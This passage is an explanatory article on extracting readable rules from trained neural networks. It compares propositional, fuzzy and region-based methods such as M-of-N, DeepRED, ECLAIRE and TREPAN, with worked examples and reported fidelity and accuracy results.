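# Rule Extraction from Neural Networks: Propositional, Fuzzy and Region-Based Methods Compared

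## What does it mean to extract rules from a trained neural network?

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a description that a person can read. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks often classify and predict well, but people can learn very little from looking at the numbers. Rule extraction replaces these numbers with readable statements of the form "if this condition holds, then the output is that". Researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1980s, and most of their methods produce one of three kinds of description. Propositional rules combine yes/no conditions on the inputs, fuzzy rules use graded conditions such as "x is high", and region-based descriptions mark out parts of the input space in which the network gives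 one answer.

### The network as a calculation

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks, in which numbers pass in one direction, from inputs to outputs, through layers of simple units. The input layer holds the features of a case, such as a patient's age and temperature. Every later unit does the same two things. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

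net = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An input with a positive weight raises the sum, and one with a negative weight lowers it. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that the bias works like a predisposition towards a high or low value before any signal arrives.

The unit then passes this sum, net, through an activation function. The oldest is the threshold function, which gives 1 when the sum is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), is a smooth version of this step that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, net), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

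A neural network usually has one or more hidden layers between its input and output layers. A classifier needs these layers to separate its classes with a bent boundary instead of a flat one. A decision procedure then converts the output numbers into a class. With a single output unit, the procedure might be "yes if the output exceeds 0.5", and with one output unit per class, it picks the class with the largest output. An extracted rule describes the network together with this procedure.

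A single unit is enough to show all of this. Let it have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, with both weights equal to 4 and a bias of −4, so that

output = sigmoid(4(x₁ + x₂ − 1)).

For x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, the sum is 2 and the output is about 0.88, which counts as "yes". For x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.5, the sum is −1.2 and the output is about 0.23, which counts as "no". The output is above 0.5 exactly when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. If we draw the possible inputs as a square, a diagonal line divides it into two triangles, with "yes" in the upper one and "no" in the lower.

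Anyone can read this unit by eye. Craven gives several reasons why larger networks are hard to read this way. The typical network in 1996 already had hundreds or thousands of weights. Hidden units combine their inputs, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. And a feature that means something to a specialist is often encoded across many hidden units, each of which also helps encode other features.

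### What an extraction has to achieve

Craven defines rule extraction as the task of taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Twenty years later, Hailesilassie (2016) quoted this definition word for word in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*.

Extracted rules must be both readable and faithful to the network, and every method has to settle somewhere between two extremes. One extreme is a printout of the weights, which reproduces the network perfectly but which nobody can read. The other is a rule like "always no", which is very easy to read but matches the example unit on only half of the square.

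Some learning methods produce readable rules directly from data, but Craven argues that for some problems networks predict better or can represent something those methods cannot. A description extracted from the network then lets a doctor check a diagnostic system before trusting it, or a scientist notice a relationship in the data that nobody had spotted.

Rule extraction normally describes the network's whole behaviour, while some other techniques explain one decision at a time. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) counted 81 distinct methods in their review, *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, of which 78 describe the entire network and 3 explain single decisions.

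### One unit, three descriptions

A rule consists of a condition (the antecedent) and the output that follows from it (the consequent). In a propositional rule, the antecedent joins yes/no conditions on single inputs with "and", "or" and "not". For the example unit, one rule is "if x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5, then yes". Whenever this rule applies, the unit outputs "yes", because two numbers above 0.5 always add up to more than 1. The unit also outputs "yes" in some cases the rule doesn't cover, such as x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3. A common variant is the M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold.

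A fuzzy description of the same unit is the pair of rules "if x₁ is high and x₂ is high, then yes; if x₁ is low and x₂ is low, then no". A membership function sets the degree, between 0 and 1, to which a value counts as "high" or "low". The simplest choice makes x itself the degree of "high" and 1 − x the degree of "low". Here "and" takes the smaller of the two degrees, and the rule that holds to the higher degree decides the answer. For x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3, the first rule holds to degree 0.3 and the second to degree 0.1, so the answer is "yes". With these choices, the rules pick the same class as the unit everywhere in the square, but only because the membership functions happen to suit this unit's weights. With a different set of weights, the rules would no longer match the unit everywhere.

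A region-based description lists regions of the input space with the network's output in each, such as "yes" throughout the triangle where x₁ + x₂ > 1 and "no" throughout the triangle where x₁ + x₂ < 1. Each triangle is a polytope, a region with flat faces defined by a set of linear inequalities. Each is also a decision region, a connected part of the input space in which the network assigns every input the same class. Many methods use boxes instead of general polytopes because boxes are easier to read, although they fit slanted boundaries badly.

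The families overlap in the rules they produce. The square in which both inputs exceed 0.5 is a box inside the "yes" triangle, and written out it looks just like the propositional rule above. Likewise, "if x₁ + x₂ > 1, then yes" is an oblique rule, meaning that its conditions are linear inequalities over several inputs, and it describes a polytope. A method counts as region-based if it first finds a region, or proves something about one, even if it prints its result as an if-then rule.

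Much of the contrast also disappears when inputs can only be 0 or 1. The example unit then gives "yes" only when both inputs are 1, so the single rule "if x₁ and x₂, then yes" (with "no" otherwise) describes it exactly. Craven points out that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes, since there are only finitely many possible inputs. This isn't guaranteed for continuous inputs, where no finite list of conditions on x₁ alone and x₂ alone can exactly match the example unit's diagonal boundary.

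### The form of the rules and the way to obtain them

How a description looks is one choice, and how a method gets it from the network is another. A decompositional method derives rules from individual units or layers and then joins them. A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, as if the network were a sealed box. An eclectic method looks at the internals but states its rules directly from inputs to outputs. (Some authors use other words: Craven calls the first kind "local" and calls methods that relate inputs directly to outputs "global".)

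Very different procedures can produce rules of the same form, as with M-of-N rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik obtained these decompositionally in 1993. Their method, as Craven describes it, groups the weights entering a unit into clusters of similar size and treats the members of a cluster as interchangeable, so only the number of active members matters. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, does not use the weights. It queries the network and uses the outputs to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class. Many of these tests are M-of-N conditions.

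A method can also use a network's internal structure without producing propositional rules. *Rule Extraction, Fuzzy ARTMAP, and Medical Databases* describes how to obtain fuzzy rules from the nodes of a type of network called fuzzy ARTMAP. The procedure discards low-confidence nodes, rounds the remaining weights to a few levels, and then translates the network into a usable set of rules. In tests on a diabetes data set, the networks were about a third of their original size after pruning and predicted somewhat better.

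Validity interval analysis, which Thrun presented in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, is the best-known example of the eclectic approach. It starts from a conjecture of the form "if the input lies in this box, then the class is C". It then assumes the opposite class and calculates, layer by layer, whether any values inside the network could produce it. If none could, the conjecture is proved. This makes the method region-based, although its results read like propositional rules.

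Reviewers disagree about how to classify this method. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, and Hailesilassie list it as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as eclectic. Eclectic seems right, since the calculation needs every weight in the network. The disagreement probably arises because the rules, like pedagogical rules, link inputs to classes without mentioning hidden units.

### How people judge the result

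The usual criteria come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*. Their taxonomy, in the summary that El Mekkaoui and colleagues give, sorts methods along five dimensions:

- the form of the rules
- the degree to which the method looks inside the network (they call this translucency)
- portability
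- the quality of the rules
- the computational cost of the extraction

*The truth will come to light*, a 1998 paper by Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, extended the scheme. According to Zhou, it added a category for methods that extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which take their own earlier states as input.

Rule quality has four parts in this taxonomy: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou writes the first two as formulas. Let X be a set of test inputs, f_N(x) the network's answer for an input x, f_R(x) the answer that the rules give, and h(x) the correct answer. Then

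fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network, and accuracy is the share on which they give the correct output.

The example unit shows how far fidelity and accuracy can differ. Suppose the extracted rule is "if x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5, then yes, otherwise no", and the test inputs are spread evenly over the square. The unit gives "yes" on half of the square, and the rule gives "yes" on a quarter that lies within that half. They disagree on a quarter of the square, so fidelity is 75%. Accuracy is measured against the correct answers instead. If the correct answer is "yes" only when both inputs exceed 0.5, the rule is 100% accurate and the network only 75%. Raising the rule's fidelity would then make it less accurate, a conflict that Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy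 dilemma.

The other measures take less explaining:

- Consistency means that rules from different training sessions give the same answers on the test inputs.
- Comprehensibility usually comes down to a count of the rules and of the conditions in each, which is easy to compute but only a stand-in for whether people understand them.
- Coverage is the share of inputs, by count or by volume, to which at least one rule applies.
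- Portability is the extent to which a method works without a special architecture or special training.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues include coverage under the name "completeness", but it is not one of the four quality measures of 1995. It matters most for region-based methods, which can leave part of the input space undescribed. In one of Thrun's experiments, the network modelled a robot arm with five joints to distinguish safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Under one extracted rule, the arm was safe whenever two of the joint angles stayed below certain limits. That rule alone covered 17.1% of all possible joint settings by volume.

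### Where the idea came from

Zhou traces the field to Stephen Gallant's 1988 article "Connectionist Expert Systems". An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions from a base of specialist knowledge, and getting the rules from human experts was the costly part of building one. Gallant's system, MACIE, learned a network from examples and used it as the knowledge base. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) had already tried the approach on an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses. Gallant found it "amusing" that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules when its knowledge base contained none.

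*Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes how the program MACIE composed rules on demand. To explain a unit's current value, MACIE took the inputs that had pushed the unit toward that value and added them to the rule one by one, starting with the largest weights. It stopped when the weights it had used outweighed all the others, because the remaining inputs could then no longer reverse the result. In a medical application, doctors judged the rules "reasonable", but Baron adds that many were not pertinent. He also notes that Gallant saw the system as a tool for knowledge engineers, not a replacement for them.

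The other two families appeared almost as early. Craven credits Hayashi with a 1991 method for fuzzy rules, which needed a specially built network. Saito and Nakano, whose first paper on the subject also dates from 1988, devised a procedure that Baron describes as growing a region around a training example. It varies one input at a time until the network's answer changes, combines the resulting ranges into a box, and then cuts out any counterexamples inside it.

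Many papers on rule extraction followed in the 1990s, and the NIPS machine-learning conference held a workshop on the topic in 1996. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that the number of papers then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had faded, and that it has risen again now that people want explanations of deep networks.

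## How are propositional rules read from a network's weights?

Reading rules from weights is easiest for a single unit whose inputs are all 0 or 1, because we can find exactly which combinations make its total input positive. The oldest decompositional methods do this for every hidden and output unit. Later methods differ mostly in how they limit the number of rules.

### Searching for sufficient inputs

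Take a unit with three yes/no inputs, a weight of 4 on each, and a bias of −6. With one input on, the sum is 4 − 6 = −2 and the output is about 0.12. With two on, the sum is 2 and the output is about 0.88. So the unit fires (gives an output near 1) whenever at least two inputs are on, and a search for the smallest sufficient sets of inputs finds three rules:

- if x₁ and x₂, then the unit fires
- if x₁ and x₃, then the unit fires
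- if x₂ and x₃, then the unit fires

A fourth rule with all three inputs is unnecessary because it would apply only where the others already do. A single M-of-N rule, "if at least 2 of x₁, x₂, x₃", replaces the three rules.

A rule must hold for all values of the inputs it leaves out, so negative weights need a little more care. Suppose the weights are 4, 4 and −3 and the bias is −2. Having x₁ on is not enough, because if x₃ is also on, the sum can be 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. The condition "x₁ and not x₃" is enough, with a sum of at least 2. The other sufficient pairs are "x₂ and not x₃" and "x₁ and x₂".

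*Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks* (González, 2017) describes KT, a version of the subset search that Fu published in 1991. KT tries the shortest antecedents first and adds conditions only where a shorter rule makes mistakes. It also limits how many conditions a rule may have. Without a limit, the search quickly becomes impractical, since a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets to check, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. However, the search misses every rule that needs more conditions than the limit allows.

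Even a successful search can produce far too many rules. A unit with a bias of −18 and ten inputs, each with a weight of 4, fires when at least five inputs are on. There are 252 ways to choose five inputs from ten, so the subset search returns 252 rules with 1,260 conditions in total. The M-of-N form needs one rule with ten conditions. It can also express everything the ordinary form can, because M = N means "and" and M = 1 means "or".

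The compression works here because all ten inputs have the same weight. Training doesn't normally produce equal weights, so a method that extracts M-of-N rules has to find or create groups of inputs that are nearly interchangeable.

### The M-of-N procedure

In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik designed their procedure for networks built from specialists' written rules, which may be incomplete or wrong. A program called KBANN translates these rules into a network, giving each term its own unit and using strong weights to connect terms that depend on each other. It also adds weak links so that training can correct the rules. Before training, the network gives exactly the same answers as the original rules.

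The extraction relies on the assumptions that each unit keeps roughly its original meaning during training and that its output stays close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik report that their trained networks met both.

Their worked example is a unit Z with seven inputs, A to G. Three of its weights are close to 6 and four are close to 1, and the weighted inputs must add up to more than 10.9 for Z to fire (a bias of −10.9). The procedure has six steps:

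1. Group the links into clusters of similar weight, and stop merging when no two clusters are closer than a set distance (they used 0.25). Here A, C and F form one cluster, and B, D, E and G the other.
2. Replace each weight by its cluster's average, which gives 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove clusters that never affect whether the unit fires. One strong input plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is too little, and two strong inputs alone give 12.2, which is enough. The weak cluster can go.
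4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, to make up for treating every unit as simply on or off.
5. Write the unit as a rule with weights and a threshold: Z fires if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F is more than 10.9.
6. Remove the numbers where possible. The result is "if at least 2 of A, C, F, then Z".

The third step is rarely this clear-cut. The usual method is to go through the training examples and drop any cluster that no example needs for its correct classification. The last step can also fail when a rule still has several clusters with different weights. The procedure may then leave the rule as a weighted sum, which is harder to read and no longer purely yes/no.

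Towell and Shavlik tested the procedure on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene, in strands 57 base pairs long. The other was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts non-coding sections out of a gene's transcript. The specialists' original rules classified only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. For each problem, Towell and Shavlik divided the examples into ten parts, trained on eight, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last, rotating until each part had been the test set. They repeated the whole process eleven times.

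On the test examples, the M-of-N rules made fewer mistakes than the rules from a subset search, with 99.5% confidence on both problems. They also did better on promoters than EITHER, a program that revises the original rules without a network. The M-of-N rules were at least as accurate as the networks they came from, while the subset rules were significantly less accurate.

In earlier runs, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both problems, but that lead disappeared once Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting. The change improved the networks but barely affected the rules, which they take as a sign that averaging the weights removes some of the overfitting. Any accuracy gained this way reduces the rules' fidelity to the network, as in Zhou's dilemma.

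The promoter network had about 3,000 links, and its extracted rules fit in a short table. The rules omit the part of the specialists' theory that required a certain physical shape of the DNA, and keep the minus-35 and minus-10 binding sites. EITHER dropped the same part, so the deletion probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of the extraction. The extracted rules also allow partial matches, whereas the original rules required every base to match. But several are weighted sums with up to seven terms, and Towell and Shavlik call the table "somewhat murky". In the journal version, *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe the rules as "human comprehensible", but this is true mainly in comparison with the network's 3,000 links.

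### Weight templates

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer worked out what weights a unit would have if it computed a given M-of-N rule perfectly. They then looked for the rule whose ideal weights were closest to the unit's actual weights.

These ideal weights form a template with one adjustable number, p. For inputs of 0 and 1, each of the N listed conditions has a weight of p, or −p if the condition is negated, and all other weights are 0. If q of the conditions are negated, the bias is (0.5 + q − M)p. For "at least 2 of x₁, x₂, x₃", the weights are p, p, p and the bias is −1.5p. Setting p = 4 gives the first example unit, with weights of 4, 4, 4 and a bias of −6.

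Most units don't match a template exactly. The unit with weights 4, 4, −3 and bias −2 is close to the template for "at least 2 of x₁, x₂, not x₃", which has weights p, p, −p and bias −0.5p. The best p is the one that makes the squared distance between template and unit as small as possible:

p = (4 + 4 + 3 + 0.5 × 2) / (3 + 0.5²) = 12 / 3.25 ≈ 3.7

Alexander and Mozer define the extraction error as this squared distance divided by the squared length of the unit's weight vector, including the bias. Here the error is 0.69/45, or about 1.5%.

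A unit can have too many possible M-of-N rules to check them all. With ten inputs there are 393,660, and with twenty there are more than 46 billion. But if the inputs are coded as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, at most one rule is worth trying for each pair of M and N, the one that uses the N largest weights. The sign of the bias rules out nearly half of the remaining pairs. That leaves 30 rules to check for ten inputs and 110 for twenty.

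On three small benchmark problems known as the MONK's problems, the extracted rules were exactly as accurate as the networks on the test data (100%, 100% and 97.2%). The results on real data were more mixed:

| Task | Network, test accuracy | Extracted rules, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Party of US legislators, from their votes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 95.8% | 95.2% |

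On the promoter task, Alexander and Mozer's method scores well below the 93–96% they quote for Towell and Shavlik's rules, but it produces a single, simpler rule, which requires at least 5 matches with a list of bases at fixed positions. They don't claim that either method is better, and they suggest theirs for cases in which someone wants the nearest symbolic reading of a unit rather than a precise formula.

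### Pruning and discretising

Both M-of-N methods treat hidden units as on or off. González describes a 1996 method by Setiono and Liu that first removes as many connections as possible and then allows each remaining hidden unit to have several activation levels.

Pruning starts during training, with a penalty that keeps weights small. After training, the method removes a link from a hidden unit to an output if its weight is below a threshold. It removes a link from an input to a hidden unit if the link's weight is still small when multiplied by the weights from that unit to the outputs. If no link meets either condition, it removes the least important input link. It then retrains the network and repeats the process until accuracy falls too far, then restores the last acceptable version.

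Next, the method discretises the hidden units' activations, which are their output values. It goes through each unit's activations on the training data one at a time. A value joins a cluster if it lies within ε of the cluster's mean, and otherwise starts a new cluster. Suppose a unit gives the values 0.02, 0.05, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.97. With ε = 0.1, these form three clusters with means of about 0.04, 0.50 and 0.97. The method then replaces each activation with its cluster mean and checks the network's accuracy. If accuracy holds, it tries a larger ε, and if not, a smaller one.

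A network with three hidden units, each with three activation levels, has at most 27 hidden states. One can then fairly easily find rules that map these states to classes and rules that map inputs to each level, and substitute one set into the other. According to González, the resulting rule sets had fewer rules than those from decision trees, though with more conditions per rule, and largely kept the network's accuracy. However, the rules describe a pruned and retrained network, so someone who wants to understand an existing network has to accept a modified copy of it.

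### Going through several layers

Most of these methods assume a single hidden layer. In 2016, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen presented *DeepRED*, a decompositional method for deeper networks, and wrote that they knew of no earlier algorithm tested on that task. It extends CRED, Sato and Tsukimoto's method, which describes a network's layers with decision trees.

DeepRED starts at the output and works backwards. It runs the training examples through the network and records every activation. For each class, it then grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer. A path through this tree gives a rule such as "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1". Growing the tree sets the thresholds, so activations don't have to be binary. DeepRED then grows a new tree for each condition, such as h₂ > 0.5, using the activations one layer further down.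 It repeats this until it has expressed every condition in terms of the inputs.

The last stage merges the layers, which multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a rule has two conditions, and each can be satisfied by any of three rules in the layer below, with two conditions each. Combining these alternatives gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four conditions each. One layer further down, each of the four conditions again has three alternatives, so every rule becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729. After a third substitution there are 4,782,969. DeepRED deletes contradictions such as "x₁ < 0.1 and x₁ > 0.2" and redundant conditions during merging, but this doesn't remove the underlying growth.

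Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks with two to five hidden layers. They compared it with a decision tree trained to predict the network's answers directly from the inputs. González reports that DeepRED did better than this tree when the pattern was hard to express as a tree, but that many attempts on larger data sets ran out of time or memory, usually during merging.

DeepRED's best result came from a network that computes eight-input parity, a function that is true when an odd number of inputs are on. Written as ordinary rules, this function needs 128 conjunctions of eight conditions each. DeepRED recovered it from far fewer examples than the direct tree needed, and its intermediate rules matched the network's internal steps exactly. But Zilke and colleagues had built this network by hand, and each unit did one clear job and had at most two incoming connections. A trained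 network is unlikely to meet these conditions.

### How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the decision trees but changed the substitution. Their method, ECLAIRE, treats a rule's whole antecedent as one yes/no question instead of translating each condition separately.

For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE first learns rules that predict the network's class from that layer's activations. One such rule might be "if h₁ > 0.3 and h₂ ≤ 0.7, then class A". ECLAIRE labels each training example "true" if both conditions hold and "false" otherwise. It then learns rules that predict this label from the inputs, keeps those that predict "true", and changes their conclusion to "class A". If one hidden-layer rule produces five input rules and another produces eight, the total is 13, whereas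 substituting condition by condition would multiply the counts. The final rule set combines the input rules from all layers and classifies inputs by majority vote, with a default class for inputs that no rule covers.

ECLAIRE's running time is therefore polynomial, whereas DeepRED's is exponential in the worst case. With the tree learner C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples, and m the largest number of units in a layer. However, ECLAIRE never describes one hidden layer in terms of the one before it, so it doesn't provide the step-by-step account of the network's reasoning that DeepRED is designed to give.

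Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks. Their version of DeepRED replaced the original tree learner with C5.0, which is stronger. As a pedagogical baseline, they also trained C5.0 on the network's predictions. The table gives the average number of rules and the fidelity.

| Task | DeepRED (C5.0 version) | ECLAIRE | C5.0 on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with 10 inputs | 9,150 rules, 88.1% | 87 rules, 91.4% | 1 rule, 53.0% |
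| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 4,141 rules, 92.3% | 48 rules, 94.7% | 22 rules, 93.0% |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 599 rules, 89.3% | 30 rules, 89.4% | 13 rules, 89.3% |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 5,143 rules, 81.0% | 396 rules, 87.4% | 58 rules, 85.4% |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 263 rules, 86.4% | 1,485 rules, 94.6% | 151 rules, 94.1% |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 16,203 rules, 4.1% | 1,219 rules, 55.7% | 468 rules, 60.3% |

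ECLAIRE clearly beats DeepRED. On MiniBooNE, DeepRED has fewer rules only because the researchers had to prune its trees heavily to finish within the six-hour limit. DeepRED's rule counts also varied so much between training runs that on XOR the standard deviation, about 16,000 rules, was larger than the average. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, because a small difference in one tree affects every product that includes it.

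The comparison with the pedagogical baseline is much closer. On the four medical and physics tasks, looking inside the network added between 0.1 and 2 percentage points of fidelity and required two to ten times as many rules. On letter recognition it lowered fidelity, although a variant of ECLAIRE that also used the raw inputs as a layer reached 64.7%. The histological task is weak evidence either way, since 91.3% of its samples belong to one class.

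XOR is the strongest case for using the hidden layers. The data had ten inputs between 0 and 1, but only the first two mattered, and the answer was "yes" when exactly one of them rounded to 1. Neither input predicts the answer on its own, so a tree that considers them one at a time has no useful first split. The network's hidden layers had already combined the two inputs, so ECLAIRE could split on the combined values. It still needed 87 rules on average for a pattern that two rules and a default can express.

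### Leaving the layers unmerged

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) avoids the merging problem by keeping each layer's rules separate and storing them as a logic program. Like DeepRED, the system works backwards from the output and uses C5.0 to describe each layer in terms of the one before it. A solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming, then classifies an input by following the rules from layer to layer. According to Trieu and Son, the program grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

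Their example is a small network that computes XOR for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Six rules describe it completely. Written out in words, they are:

- The class is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer, call it b, is at most −0.372.
- The class is 1 if that condition does not hold.
- b is at most −0.372 if a unit in the first hidden layer, a, is at most 0.223.
- b is also at most −0.372 if a is above 0.746.
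- a is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0.
- a is above 0.746 if both inputs are 1.

A reader can follow the calculation from start to finish, which isn't possible with ECLAIRE's pooled rules.

Trieu and Son tested the system on two synthetic data sets. The first was the ten-input XOR problem from the ECLAIRE tests. With one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units, the networks were 95.1–96.3% accurate and the extracted programs 92.6–94%. In the second, the answer depended on three inputs instead of two, and the networks were 90.3–92.3% accurate. The extracted programs were only 80.7–83.4% accurate, but an ordinary decision tree trained on the data reached only 52.3%.

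They also counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules and found that only a few units mattered much. A new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128 was about as accurate as the original (92.1% against 91.9%), so the rules were useful for redesigning the network even where they matched it imperfectly.

It is less clear how faithful the programs are to the network. Trieu and Son define "fidelity" as the ratio of the program's accuracy to the network's, which doesn't show whether the two agree on individual inputs. In their best case, the network was wrong on 3.7% of inputs and the program on 6%. The two could therefore disagree on anywhere from 2.3% of inputs, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, to 9.7%, if they don't overlap at all. The test was also narrow, covering only two synthetic problems, and Trieu and Son acknowledge that a program for a large network may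 be too long to inspect by eye.

### Units that are neither on nor off

The subset search and the M-of-N methods can produce rules that wrongly predict whether a unit fires when its inputs take values in the middle of the range. The 2-of-3 rule for the earlier unit, with weights of 4, 4, 4 and a bias of −6, is correct when every input is 0 or 1, but inputs that come from hidden units can fall in between. If two inputs are 0.6 and the third is 0, two count as on and the rule predicts that the unit will fire, but the sum is 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, so it doesn't. If the inputs are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, only one counts as on and the rule predicts that the unit won't fire, but the sum is 0.8, so it does.

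Unit a in the small XOR network, for example, has three useful output ranges. It uses the tanh activation function, which ranges from −1 to 1, and outputs roughly 0.22 when both inputs are 0, 0.70 or 0.75 when they differ, and 0.92 when both are 1. If "on" means "above zero", the unit is always on and carries no information. Thresholds chosen by a decision tree can separate the three ranges, as can Setiono and Liu's clusters, but no on/off rule can.

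In Alexander and Mozer's method, a small best-fitting p is a sign of the problem, because small weights keep a unit in the middle of its range. Other researchers reduce the problem by changing the network. Fu made the sigmoid steeper during training in one version of KT, and González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, retrain a finished network to make extraction easier. In her earlier thesis, González trained networks on known logical functions and tried to recover them. Removing connections and pushing activations towards their extremes both helped significantly, but she warns that a given network may lose accuracy if pushed that far.

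### Concepts spread over many units

A network's rules can be unreadable even when its units are all either on or off. Suppose ten hidden units each respond to a slightly different mixture of symptoms and together indicate whether a patient has an infection. An output unit gives each of them a weight of 1 and has a bias of −5.5, so it fires when at least six are on. The extracted rule is "if at least 6 of h₁ to h₁₀, then infection". Without this M-of-N form, the output unit alone would need 210 rules. The M-of-N rule is correct, but none of its ten conditions matches a named medical concept, and each needs a complicated rule of its own.

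Towell and Shavlik avoided this by starting from specialists' rules, which gave every unit a meaning before training. They state that their method works only for these knowledge-based networks, because networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. González adds that the method had trouble even with knowledge-based networks when training moved the hidden units too far from their original meaning.

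DeepRED, ECLAIRE and xDNN(ASP) don't need named units, since they use activations only as numbers to split on. But their trees test one unit at a time, so approximating a concept that depends on the sum of many units takes many splits, and each split adds conditions or rules.

With images, even the inputs have no useful names. In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) point out that logical expressions are readable because their symbols are close to ordinary language, which single pixels are not. A rule with conditions on 784 separate pixels could match a network perfectly and still leave a reader knowing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

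## How are propositional rules learned from a network's answers alone?

A pedagogical method avoids the problems with hidden units by using only the network's inputs and outputs. It feeds inputs to the network, records the predicted class for each, and uses an ordinary learning program to fit rules or a decision tree to these pairs. It doesn't use the correct classes, because the goal is to describe the network, including its mistakes.

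As in DeepRED, each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf can be read as a rule. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the rules never contradict each other and cover every input.

An ordinary tree learner has little data for choosing the lower tests in a tree, because each test divides the examples. If 400 examples split evenly at every test, only 25 are left in each branch after four tests. A learner with access to a network can generate as many new inputs as it needs and use the network to label them.

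### How TREPAN works

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN method first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their labels with the network's predictions. It then grows a decision tree one test at a time. The network acts as an oracle, the learning-theory term for a source that gives the class of any input on request.

**Drawing inputs.** TREPAN doesn't choose a test or a class at a node until it has a minimum number of inputs there. The minimum was 1,000 in the 1995 experiments and 10,000 in the later ones Craven describes. If 60 training examples reach a node and the minimum is 1,000, TREPAN generates another 940 inputs that satisfy all the tests above the node.

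To make these inputs realistic, TREPAN estimates from the training data how often each feature takes each value. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve on every training value and adds the curves up. It then draws each feature's value separately, which can produce unlikely combinations, such as a patient who is very tall and weighs very little. TREPAN partly corrects for this lower in the tree. If a statistical test shows that the distribution has changed among the training examples that reach a given point, it makes new estimates from those examples.

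To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the classes, measured by information gain (how much the condition reduces uncertainty about the class). It then tries to improve this condition by expanding it into an M-of-N test. Each step adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one, so "2 of x₁, x₂" can become "2 of x₁, x₂, x₃" or "3 of x₁, x₂, x₃". The search keeps the two best candidates at each stage and rejects changes that don't significantly change how the inputs divide. Finally, TREPAN removes any condition the test doesn't need.

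**Choosing where to grow.** Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node N with the highest value of

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one node, with 95% fidelity, and 10% reach another, with 70% fidelity. The values are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second node, where there is more disagreement to remove.

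**Stopping.** A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. If every input seen so far has the same class, the number it needs is

m = z²(1 − ε)/ε,

where ε is the share of exceptions it will tolerate and z depends on the confidence level. For 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, z is about 1.645 and m is 52. The user also sets a maximum number of tests, which was 15 in the 1995 experiments and 31 in the later ones. TREPAN can save the tree after each expansion and return the one that agrees best with the network on examples it has held back.

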